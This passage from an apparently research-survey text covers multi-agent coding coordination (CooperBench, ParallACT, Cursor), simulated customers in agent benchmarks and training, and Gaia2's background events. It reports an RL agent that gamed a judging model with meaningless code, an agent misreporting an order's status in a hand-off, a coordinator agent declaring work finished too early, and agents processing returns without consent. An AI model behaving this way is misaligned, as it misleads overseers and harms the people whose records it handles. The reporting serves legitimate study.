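| GPT-5.5, about 650 | Shared git | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5, about 640 | A lead and a member with shared files | 56% | 61% |

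With messages alone, GPT-5.5 still lost almost half its success rate. The small samples are noisy. In a second run on the 50 tasks, the single agent beat the pair with shared git, 54% to 50%. On the large set, chance would produce a gap as big as the one between 51% and 56% about one time in ten if the tasks were independent.

In the best arrangement, the lead agent wrote its own feature and also combined both agents' features into a single version. The two agents shared a task list and a folder for notes and unfinished code. They succeeded on 31 of the 50 tasks. Without the folder they succeeded on 15, and without the task list on 20. Removing a formal system of requests and replies raised the number to 35.

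Two agents were slower than one and only slightly more successful. The median task took two agents 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for one. In the pair, the other agent typically finished in 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead's extra work then took about as long again. In 87% of the pair's failures, the tests couldn't run on the combined code.

Some of the remaining failures come from the benchmark. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If nobody can pass those, the highest possible score on the full set is 72%.

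Du and colleagues also tried to make agents' agreements binding. In their system, Relic, agents respond to repeated problems by proposing rules, such as requiring a review of any change to a shared function, and software enforces the approved ones. In a test on other programming tasks, new agents with no inherited rules scored 25.4% for correct behaviour, agents that received the rules as text scored 34.6%, and agents whose rules the software enforced scored 41.2%. On the 47 CooperBench tasks, the Relic pair solved 28 and a single agent 26, which is too close to show that the pair was better.

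A second agent may also add less as models improve. *TeamBench* (2026) compares single agents with teams whose members have separate, enforced roles. Working in a team raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 20 percentage points, but raised the stronger Opus 4.7's by only 2.2. Two other models with good solo scores did worse in teams.

### Agents working for different people

In CooperBench, the agents know that they have a partner. In a large company, programmers may instead send agents to work on the same code without the agents knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with a benchmark called ParallACT, released in November 2026. Each of its 155 scenarios gives two agents separate requests for one repository.

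In the 70 complementary scenarios, the agents must agree on an interface. Otherwise, one agent may write a lookup function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In the 85 contradictory scenarios, the requests change the same code in ways that fail when combined. One request might add a choice of fields to a function and the other a compact output format, both in the same argument position. Giving the function two separate arguments would solve this, but somebody has to design that change.

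The researchers combined the agents' work in three ways: applying both patches, using git's ordinary merge, and using a model to resolve any conflicts. They counted a scenario as a success if any of the three produced code that met both requests. Cost is a weighted token count in which an output token counts five times as much as a fresh input token. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 85 of the scenarios, with costs relative to one agent given both requests.

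| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Agent B starts from agent A's finished code | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, told that a peer exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel, with messages in a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
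| Parallel, with checkpoints and separate inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Parallel, with messages and the partner's full request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Dividing cost by success rate gives the cost of one working result. For contradictory requests, this is about 1.6 for the single agent, 2.2 when one agent follows another, and 7.3 for two agents unaware of each other. The checkpoints doubled the success rate, but the agents used so many more tokens that each working result still cost 7.0.

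Seeing a partner's finished code was therefore far more useful than talking to a partner who was still working. Six combinations of open-weight models and harnesses gave a similar result. On contradictory requests, their average success rate was 19% when the agents were unaware of each other and 60% when they worked one after the other. But working in turns doesn't suit a company with hundreds of agents, since each would have to wait for all those ahead of it.

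Better merging made little difference to Opus 4.8's success rate. When the agents were unaware of each other, contradictory requests succeeded 10% of the time with both patches applied, 14% with git's merge and 16% when the model did the merging. In 58% of the failures on these requests across the parallel arrangements, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination worked. Failures on complementary requests were often harder to notice. In 53% of them, the code merged but the two halves didn't match in a name, an argument or the form of the data.

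The agents usually discussed the right subject, and 59% of conversations about contradictory requests reached a concrete agreement. But agents never read about a third of the messages, and they read only 21–23% before making their first edit. Some good agreements also failed, for instance because each agent left the merging to the other. When the agents knew each other's requests, they usually decided who would own the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one.

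Mediratta and colleagues selected scenarios in which the requests interact, so these rates don't show how often real requests do so.

### Warnings and advance plans

Some tools watch agents' files and warn an agent when its work overlaps with someone else's. To prevent a conflict, the warning has to arrive before the agent writes its own change. Suppose two agents start together, agent A edits `checkout.py` after 40 seconds, and agent B edits it after 50. A tool that checks the files every 30 seconds detects A's edit at 60 seconds, after B has made its conflicting edit. Checking more often helps, but agent B must also finish generating its current step before it can read the warning.

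*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) compares warnings with planning in advance on NP-Bench, a benchmark released in October 2026. The planner receives a list of the files each task will change and the interfaces each task uses. It schedules tasks to run at the same time only if they change different files, and it merges a task that changes an interface before any task that uses that interface. In the shop, both agents could work at once, but agent A's rename would merge first, and agent B would receive the new argument name before starting.

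| Nine scripted scenarios | No coordination | Warnings | Plan in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that merged and worked | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Merge conflicts | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Lines to rework | 54 | 49 | 0 |

Warnings worked as well as planning when one task followed another, because they had time to arrive, but they were no better than no coordination when agents edited at the same time. The planner's perfect score is not very surprising, because tasks that change different files can't conflict over the same lines, as Muku acknowledges, and the scripted agents always followed the plan. The scenarios test the scheduling and the timing of warnings, but not whether a planner could work out which files each task would touch, because Muku, who also built the planner, supplied those lists by hand.

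Tests with real models answer part of this objection. One agent changed an invoice amount from dollars to cents and renamed the field, while another wrote code that used it. With Claude Opus 4.8, the two agents' changes worked together in all 15 runs that used the planner and in none of the runs that used warnings. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five runs with the planner. In a separate test, all five agents that the planner told to stay out of a file did so.

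These tests don't show that timing caused the difference, because the planner told the second agent exactly how the field would change, while the warning was only that a teammate might be editing something. A detailed warning that arrived late would have been a fairer comparison. CooperBench also suggests that fast delivery isn't enough, because agents' messages appeared in their partner's next prompt but didn't improve success.

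A planner in a real project would have to predict which files an agent will change, and agents often discover this only as they work. If agent A decides halfway through to rename the argument, a plan made beforehand can't include that. *Claim Plane* proposes letting agents declare their intended changes and update those declarations as they work. A larger test on 30 pairs of CooperBench features is planned.

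### How Cursor's scheme changed

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project, mainly to build a web browser from scratch. At first, the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. They held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without holding it. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would have.

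Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. This was more reliable, but the agents chose small, safe tasks and left the hard ones. A claim system can stop two agents from doing the same task without giving any agent a reason to take a difficult one.

The next designs gave agents different roles. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account of the same work, describes a design in which a planner wrote a plan, an executor carried it out through workers, and a judge decided whether to continue. The slowest worker delayed the others, and the plan couldn't adapt to new discoveries. Cursor then let the executor plan as well, but the executor had so many jobs that it began to stop at random, do the work itself and declare the project finished too early.

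In Cursor's final design, a main planner creates tasks and can pass part of the project to subplanners. Workers each complete one task in their own copy of the repository and report back without talking to each other. Cursor had also used an integrator, an agent that checked and combined everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. If combining one piece of work takes 2 minutes 12 seconds, as it did for the CooperBench lead, a single integrator can handle about 27 an hour, while Cursor's system peaked at around 1,000 commits an hour.

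Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to work perfectly. Under that requirement, one small error brought the system to a halt because many agents tried to fix it at once and interfered with each other. Lin found that when some errors were allowed, their number stayed small and steady, and suggests having an agent clean up a separate copy before release. Allowing errors was reasonable for an experimental browser not meant for outside users, but a shop taking real payments couldn't tolerate the same errors in its live code.

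These accounts come from Cursor itself, which ran no controlled comparisons and changed its models and instructions along with the scheme. They are better evidence of how each design failed than of how much the final one helped.

### People editing beside agents

People rarely write lock files or announce their plans to an agent. Their unsaved edits may exist only in a text editor, where neither git nor a harness's file check can detect them. If an agent changes the same file before the person saves, the save could erase the agent's work. Many editors warn about this, but the person then has to combine the two versions.

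Makers of coding tools often avoid the problem by giving the agent its own worktree. Where people and agents share files, warnings may help the people more than the agents, because people work more slowly. As Muku notes, programmers have long used tools that show what their colleagues are changing, and a warning about an agent's edit could reach a person well before they finish their own.

An agent may overwrite someone else's work even when it can see that work. In ParallACT's experiments where one agent followed another, 79% of the lines the first agent added for contradictory requests survived. Showing the second agent the history of those edits raised the share of handovers in which it overwrote them from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often compared the earlier edits with their own request and took them for failed attempts at it. The earlier work came from an agent,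 so the rate for a person's edits could be different. But the result is a reason to tell an agent what a colleague's change is for, not just who made it.

An agent may also misidentify the source of a change. Du and colleagues describe an incident at the company Prime Intellect in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code, suspected its subagents, and told its "research advisors" to work read-only.

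The two large company runs offer little evidence about how agents cope with people's edits, because neither account describes people editing the code alongside the agents. The most relevant example is a smaller Cursor project, in which agents spent over three weeks converting the company's own editor from one interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. Cursor's programmers presumably kept changing the editor during that time, but Lin doesn't explain how the agents handled those changes. When Lin wrote, the result had passed Cursor's early automated checks but still needed careful review.

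## Simulated users and colleagues

An agent can learn to work with people only if its training includes people or something that stands in for them. Developers usually have a second language model play the person.

### How to build a simulated person

A *simulated user* is a language model whose prompt gives it a role, a goal and some private information. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve customers, expresses this as

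u_i = π_u(Φ_u, g_i, h_<i)

Here u_i is the customer's message at turn i, Φ_u is the set of rules for how the customer behaves, g_i is the goal, and h_<i is the conversation so far. The agent replies or calls its tools, and then the model playing the customer writes the next message. In most designs the conversation ends when that model writes a predefined stop marker.

The designer splits the information between the simulated customer and the agent. The customer has the goal and the preferences but can't see the company's records, its internal rules or the agent's tool calls. The agent knows the rules and has tools to read and change the records, but it has to get the goal from the customer.

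*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to play the customers of an online shop and an airline. One of GPT-4's instructions describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief."

The customer's mood affects only the wording, but the preferences have to determine the outcome, because at the end of the conversation the environment compares the database with a single correct version. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer asked for. If the instruction left the payment method open, the customer might choose a different one each time, and an agent that handled the request correctly could still fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected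 those that the agent rarely or never solved.

### A keyboard and a thermostat

Another instruction describes Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from one order for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky, full-size keyboard with coloured lighting, he will accept one without lighting. The GPT-4o agent starts with none of this information. Its rules allow only one exchange per order and require it to collect all the items first.

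The customer opens by mentioning "a couple of exchanges". He declines to give his email address, so the agent identifies him by name and postcode. It asks for the details, and he describes only the keyboard. The agent finds that the exact model is out of stock and offers two others. He picks one and confirms, and the agent makes the exchange. He mentions the thermostat only after that.

| What the agent needed | Where the information was | Did the agent have it before acting? |
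|---|---|---|
| The customer's identity | With the customer | Yes, by asking |
| The keyboard he wanted | With the customer | Yes, by asking |
| Which keyboards were in stock | In the shop's records | Yes, by looking them up |
| Which substitute he would accept | With the customer | Yes, by offering two |
| That he also wanted a new thermostat | With the customer | No |
| That an order allows only one exchange | In the agent's rules | Yes, but it didn't apply the rule |

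The second exchange fails because the first one changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The agent hands the case to a human colleague, and the conversation scores 0. In its note to the colleague, the agent insists that the order is still marked as delivered, although the shop's software had returned the new status a few messages earlier. This resembles a stale read, except that the agent had made the change itself.

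The agent could probably have prevented all of this by asking one more question before the first exchange. A coding task gives the agent no practice in asking such questions if the issue text contains all the information the agent will get.

### People who only answer

The customers in τ-bench can talk to the agent but can't touch the records. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimate for that task is

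C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. If every task had the same 61.2% chance of success, eight successes in a row would happen only about 2% of the time. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates co-workers at an imaginary software company, with 175 tasks and servers for code, documents, project tracking and chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the co-workers, each with a profile that gives their name, role, responsibilities and projects. The agent can message them on the chat server to get information that the task description leaves out. In one finance task, it has to find the right director, David Wong, and ask him about some ambiguous questions.

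Each task has checkpoints worth points, some of them for collaboration, such as asking the right person. The partial score is

S = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The best of twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%, which implies that it earned about 48% of the points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also graded the checkpoints that a simple program couldn't, so the colleague and the grader may have shared some misunderstandings.

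Newer models have since replaced all of those that earned these scores. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 on all 165 τ-bench tasks. It completed 77.8% with the most favourable simulated customers, while GPT-4o's two scores from 2024 average about 53% across the same number of tasks. The improvement is only approximate, because the simulators differed and later audits found faults in some of the tasks and rewards. Models have also advanced since GPT-5.2.

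Colleagues play a more active part in newer simulated workplaces. *AutoBuddy* (2026), released in November, generates an organisation and places the agent in one employee's workspace, with mail, chat, a calendar and files. The agent has to use colleagues' requests and other evidence to work out what needs doing. For business tasks, the grader checks the final state of each record that the task should have changed.

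### Reinforcement learning with simulated customers

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained two small open models, the versions of Qwen3.5 with 2 and 4 billion parameters, in conversation with simulated customers. They used GRPO, which scores each attempt against others at the same task. The tasks came from the shop in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and from ToolWOZ, which involves booking restaurants, hotels and trains.

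Most simulated customers state every detail clearly, but real customers often don't. To imitate this, Bao and colleagues split each reply into sentences and gave each sentence a fixed probability of being replaced by a note saying it was inaudible. The simulated customer's history still contained its full replies, so it couldn't tell from them that anything was missing. The task, the customer's knowledge and the reward stayed the same, so any difference in success came from the missing sentences. The table gives success rates for the larger model, with a masking probability of 40%.

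| Test | Untrained | Trained with full replies | Trained with masked replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench shop, full replies | 46.7% | 53.9% | 47.1% |
| τ²-bench shop, masked replies | 32.0% | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| ToolWOZ, full replies | 77.3% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| ToolWOZ, masked replies | 69.0% | 74.6% | 74.8% |

Training with full replies helped this model on both sets of tasks. The smaller model's results on the τ²-bench shop were mixed. When the test masked 40% of sentences, its success rate rose from 30.7% to 38.9% after training with the same masking, but fell to 26.5% after training with 20% masking. Training with masked replies was not reliably better than training with full replies at preparing either model for masked replies. The few differences in favour of masked training were mostly smaller than the 6.1-point spread between three runs of the same configuration.

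Telling the agent to expect incomplete replies made it ask five times as often after a masked turn, but its success changed by less than two points. The agents were bad at recognising what was missing, and listed as missing about half of the details they had already received.

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a turn that asks for a missing date gets as much as one that repeats a failed search. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes how the penalty for a failed conversation easily outweighs the small reward for a useful look-up when the designer adds a reward for each turn.

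Bao and colleagues instead have the agent write down, before each action, what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is getting it. Their method, STAGPO, then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation:

A_turn = A_attempt + (G − Ḡ) / (σ + ε)

A_attempt is the usual GRPO score, G is the final reward discounted by 5% for each remaining turn, and Ḡ is the average of G over the turns in that situation. σ is the spread of rewards on the task, and ε is a small constant. The method caps the second term so that no single turn counts too much.

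With masked replies in both training and testing, STAGPO raised the smaller model's ToolWOZ score from 72.0% to 76.8%. The strongest competing method, *InfoPO* (2026), reached 74.0%. STAGPO began from 33 worked dialogues and GRPO didn't, but another method that began from the same dialogues scored 57.9%, so the dialogues alone don't explain the gain. However, the 4.8-point gain is within the spread that Bao and colleagues measured between identical runs.

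Good test tasks are also hard to find. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents in conversation with users, tests on both τ-bench and τ²-bench. The reward-calibration study trains on τ-bench and treats τ²-bench as unseen tasks. But the airline parts of the two benchmarks each have 50 tasks, 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. If τ²-bench largely contains corrected τ-bench tasks, a high score on it is weaker evidence that the agent can handle new tasks.

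### People who also change the system

A customer whose phone has no signal may have to change a setting that the phone company can't reach. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a simulated customer 30 tools for a mock phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it. The agent can turn on roaming for the customer's account, which changes how the phone behaves. Only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to find out that it is on and ask the customer to turn it off.

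Each task combines faults from 15 groups. The combinations give 2,285 possible tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Each fault has a function that causes it, a list of tool calls that fix it, and a check on the final state. Because the phone is a program, the simulated customer can look at its status bar instead of inventing an answer. Human reviewers found customer errors in 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the phone conversations. Errors serious enough to ruin the task occurred in six of 50 shop conversations and three of 50 phone conversations, a difference that could easily be chance.

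In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone tasks, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the phone tasks, the best result among the four models tested. Like the τ-bench scores, these results provide little information about current agents.

The comparison between working alone and guiding a customer will probably stay relevant longer. When the agent had the customer's tools and did everything itself, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher than when it guided the customer. Some of that gap arose because the agent working alone also received a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success. Much of the rest probably comes from the difficulty of guiding the customer.

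In the earlier notation, the next state depends on both parties' actions, as P(s′|s,a,b). But the two sides take turns, and the simulated customer mostly acts when the agent asks, so the agent practices directing another person's actions but gets very little practice noticing unannounced changes. OpenAI has gone further with its coding models by simulating a user who edits the same files during the task.

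Training an agent with a simulated customer who takes actions requires that customer to be reliable. InfoPO rewrote the phone customer's instructions after analysing failures, so that the customer must check the phone before answering a question about it, carry out one step at a time, and end the conversation only when the problem is solved. These rules remove a lot of noise from the reward, but real customers guess, skip steps and hang up. Bao and colleagues avoided the issue by using shop tasks in which the customer has no tools, so success depended on the agent's actions alone. Their gains therefore don't show that an agent can learn to guide a customer who acts.

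### Two agents learning at once

Bao and colleagues kept the model playing the customer fixed while the agent learned. If the other party is trained at the same time, its policy changes with every update, which creates the shifting environment described earlier.

Joint training also makes credit harder to assign. Suppose agent A fixes the shop's tax bug correctly in four of eight attempts, agent B adds gift cards correctly in four of eight, and their successes are independent. Both get a reward of 1 only if the combined code works, which happens in two attempts on average. With two successes, GRPO gives those attempts a score of +1.73 and the other six a score of −0.58. Half of A's correct attempts therefore get a negative score because B failed. A's four correct attempts average +0.58, compared with +1 if A trained alone.

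Grading each agent's work with a correct reference version of the partner's code would restore the +1, but neither agent would gain by adapting to the other. Training one agent at a time while the other stays fixed makes learning more stable, though each may adapt to its partner's quirks. Two copies of one model might also settle on conventions that a human colleague wouldn't recognise.

There is much less evidence for training agents together than for training them with simulated customers. Li and colleagues conclude from their survey that existing environments are poorly suited to several agents. CooperBench and ParallACT have two agents work on the same code, and *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) replaces some apps with agents that the main agent must message. But these three benchmarks test models after training, so none of them shows a gain from joint training.

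### Simulated customers compared with real people

Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people and kept the agent the same. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 participants, gave each a customer's instructions, and collected three conversations per task. They then ran 31 models as simulated customers on the same tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom did four of 18 shop tasks.

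| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 165, shop and airline | 18, shop only |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50% on average |

In Zhou and colleagues' study, most general-purpose models made the agent seem to perform better than it did with people, by up to 14 points. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people made it seem to perform worse, apparently because they were bad at following the task instructions.

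Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from 0% to 100% success in five simulated runs, so the simulated average is 50%. At some difficulty levels, the errors are larger than the error in the average, and they go in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it never solved with the simulated customer, but with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

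Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that solves a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so if tasks are chosen because the agent scored zero on them, it will usually do better on a second test. The result for moderately difficult tasks is more worrying, because it matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulators tend to make agents look too good.

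The simulator's error is larger for some groups of users than for others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real results across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An agent tuned on simulated customers could therefore seem ready for everyone while serving some people much worse.

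The simulated customers were too polite and too forthcoming. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. People also complained more when the agent made mistakes. In a sample of failed conversations that Seshadri and colleagues reviewed, the customer was the main cause of failure in 62.2% of those with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Training on simulated conversations alone would therefore give an agent too little practice at repairing misunderstandings.

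A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate a customer more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into a score from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the simulators, with 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Prompting gave mixed results. A prompt based on the study's findings lowered one model's score from 70.9 to 64.6, but Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some groups by telling the simulator to be less polite.

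Participants often disagreed with the automatic reward about whether the agent had succeeded, and judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward is too narrow, and in some cases the agent may have correctly refused a request. But a customer can't see the database and may leave satisfied while the record is wrong, so for shared records the customer's opinion and the final state are both worth checking.

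### Training risks

An agent can learn behavior that works best with one particular simulator. Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Bao and colleagues trained agents with either a small or a large version of OpenAI's open model as the customer. After four epochs (passes through the training tasks), the agents did better with the customer they had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight epochs, this advantage had reversed. The study was exploratory, but it suggests that the effect may be hard to predict from a single checkpoint.

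A simulated customer who volunteers everything also teaches the agent not to ask questions. The simulator's instruction must have enough detail to determine the one correct outcome, so it nearly contains the answer. If the simulated Yusuf Rossi had listed both items in his first message, the agent might well have passed, and training would have reinforced acting on the first request without checking for others. One simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study gave 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

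Simulated customers can also be too easily satisfied. In one τ-bench conversation, the customer approved the wrong lamp without checking its features. Yao and colleagues also point out that an agent can process a return without asking for the customer's consent and still get a reward of 1. An agent trained this way could learn to treat confirmation as a formality, which would be a bad habit when handling other people's records.

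Tighter rules for the simulator can remove useful practice. T1-Bench sensibly forbids its simulated customers to behave like assistants, but it also keeps them from making requests that the available tools can't meet, so an agent trained with such customers would get no practice in refusing impossible requests.

Every reply from the simulated customer requires another model call. These calls accounted for $0.23 of the $0.61 cost per shop task in τ-bench and $0.059 of the $0.145 cost per task in τ²-bench, about 40% in both cases. At the τ²-bench price, simulating the customer in 100,000 training conversations would cost $5,900.

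The simulator's mistakes may be a bigger problem than its cost. Suppose an agent would solve a task in all eight of its attempts, but the simulated customer ruins one by contradicting its own goal. Without the mistake, GRPO would give every attempt a score of 0. With it, the seven successes get +0.38 and the ruined attempt gets −2.65, although the agent did nothing wrong. At the 12% rate of serious errors in the τ²-bench shop conversations, about 64% of groups of eight would contain at least one ruined attempt.

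Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and both easy and hard cases. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated result isn't reliable. They also advise against using the same human conversations both to improve a simulator and to judge it. The study's participants role-played customers, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to coding, where the other person may be a colleague with unfinished work of their own.

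## Background activity that changes the environment

A *background event* is a change to the environment that the agent did not cause, such as a colleague pushing a commit to a shared system or a nightly job refreshing a table. A simulated customer, by contrast, mostly acts when the agent says something. To include background events in training, a designer writes a schedule of which events occur during a rollout and when. In the notation used earlier, the schedule replaces π(b|s), the colleague's policy, so the designer chooses each b in advance.

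### Event schedules and triggers

Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE) is a platform for building environments of this kind, and Froger and colleagues built the Gaia2 benchmark on it. An ARE environment is a set of apps, such as email, chat, a calendar and a shop, that each store data and have tools for reading or changing it. The agent, the user and the simulation can all use these tools, so a scheduled email from a friend arrives in the same mailbox that the agent is searching. ARE logs everything that happens, including the agent's tool calls, as a timestamped event.

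Scheduled events form a graph, in which an event can occur only after all the events that lead to it. A designer can set an event off in several ways:

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| A fixed time | A friend's message arrives one minute after the start |
| A delay after another event | A supplier replies 30 seconds after the agent writes to them |
| A condition that ARE checks at intervals | The driver cancels a ride, but only if the agent has booked one |

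Conditions are necessary because the designer can't know in advance what the agent will do. A driver can't cancel a ride that nobody booked.

ARE's simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so an event can occur after the agent reads something but before it acts on it. If the agent calls a tool to wait, ARE jumps from one event to the next, so a scenario that would last hours takes minutes.

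The designer also decides which events the agent is notified of. At the lowest notification level, the agent receives only the user's messages. At the medium level, which Gaia2 uses by default, it is also notified of new emails and chats, cancelled rides or orders, and calendar changes by other people. The highest level adds changes such as new products in the shop. The agent can look for changes without a notification, for example by opening the inbox, so a lower level tests whether it checks unprompted.

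### Gaia2's scenarios

Gaia2 takes place on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. It has ten "universes", each holding the data of one invented person, with 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of contacts, messages and other content. People wrote 800 scenarios, 160 in each of five categories:

- Execution requires a series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under.
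- Search requires only reading and an answer.
- Ambiguity contains requests that are contradictory or impossible, which the agent should report.
- Adaptability contains events that force the agent to revise what it has done.
- Time requires actions at set moments.

Two more categories, Noise and Agent2Agent, modify a subset of 160 scenarios. Noise adds random tool failures, altered tools and irrelevant events, and Agent2Agent replaces apps with other agents.

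Adaptability scenarios come closest to shared state. In one, the user is meeting a friend, Kaida, to view a property. The agent makes the arrangements and reports to the user. If Kaida then replies that she prefers another property or time, the agent must replace the listing and reschedule. Every Adaptability scenario follows this order of request, action, report, event and revision, and includes some misleading events.

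These are mild background events. Each one follows from something the agent did, such as sending a message, although another person decides the event's content. The user also mentions in the request what may happen and what the agent may do about it, and the default notifications announce new messages. A colleague's commit has none of these features. Froger and colleagues distinguish *dependent* events, which follow from the agent's actions, from *independent* ones, which happen anyway. Adaptability scenarios use only dependent events. Independent events appear in Time scenarios, for example when a product becomes available and the agent has to buy it immediately.

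### How Gaia2 checks changes

For each scenario, the annotators wrote the smallest set of state-changing actions that completes the task. The verifier ignores everything the agent read and compares the agent's changes with that set. It first checks that the agent used each state-changing tool exactly as many times as it appears in the set, then pairs the actions one by one. Values such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text is equivalent. The agent may perform independent actions in any order but must respect dependencies, and some actions must fall within a time window.

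Many environments check only whether the final state matches a correct one. In slides for a 2026 conference, Froger and colleagues argue that this check can pass an agent that destroys something and then repairs it. If an agent deletes a colleague's calendar entry and adds it again, the final calendar may look right, but their verifier counts two extra changes and fails the run. The verifier also checks only the agent's own actions, so it doesn't have to work out who made each change in the final state.

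Gaia2's strict checking also fails an agent that sends the right message through the wrong chat app. The method would be harder to use for coding agents, because Gaia2 labels every tool as either reading or changing the environment, whereas one shell command can do either or both.

The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model judging the whole run by itself. But when Froger and colleagues used an early version as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its answers with long, meaningless code that made the judging model wrongly approve them. Adding a check on answer style stopped this.

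### Results by category

The table gives the share of scenarios that four models passed in the original tests, averaged over three runs.

| Category | GPT-5 (high reasoning) | Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 69.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% | 34.2% |
| Search | 79.6% | 60.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% |
| Ambiguity | 51.9% | 27.3% | 18.1% | 8.3% |
| Adaptability | 40.4% | 42.1% | 17.5% | 24.0% |
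| Time | 0.0% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Noise | 35.4% | 31.2% | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Agent2Agent | 17.9% | 32.5% | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Average | 42.1% | 37.8% | 25.8% | 20.1% |

GPT-5's zero for Time mostly reflects slow answers, since it scored 34.4% when generating text took no simulated time.

The Adaptability scores measure more than the ability to adapt. ARE releases the next event only if the agent's work so far has passed the verifier. This saves computing time, but an agent that makes an early mistake never sees the event. If the first half of an Adaptability scenario were as hard as an Execution task, GPT-5 would have reached the event in 69.2% of runs and handled it in 58% of those. The first half is probably easier than that, in which case GPT-5 would have reached the event more often and handled it less than 58% of the time.

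Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* doesn't show how newer models do, because its latest entry dates from 30 September 2025 and GPT-5 is still first. The best recent evidence is Apple's *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), which ran the 800 core scenarios with several newer models in three commercial or open harnesses. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code did best, with 62.8%, compared with GPT-5's average of 48.2% over the same five categories, so overall performance has improved. But no combination of model and harness exceeded 37.5% on Adaptability, which is lower than both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored in 2025.

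The harnesses differ from the one Froger and colleagues used, and slower responses can lower a score, so this doesn't prove that newer models adapt worse. The tests also didn't include the strongest models available by October 2026. Still, most of the improvement on Gaia2 seems to have come from tasks in which nothing unexpected happens.

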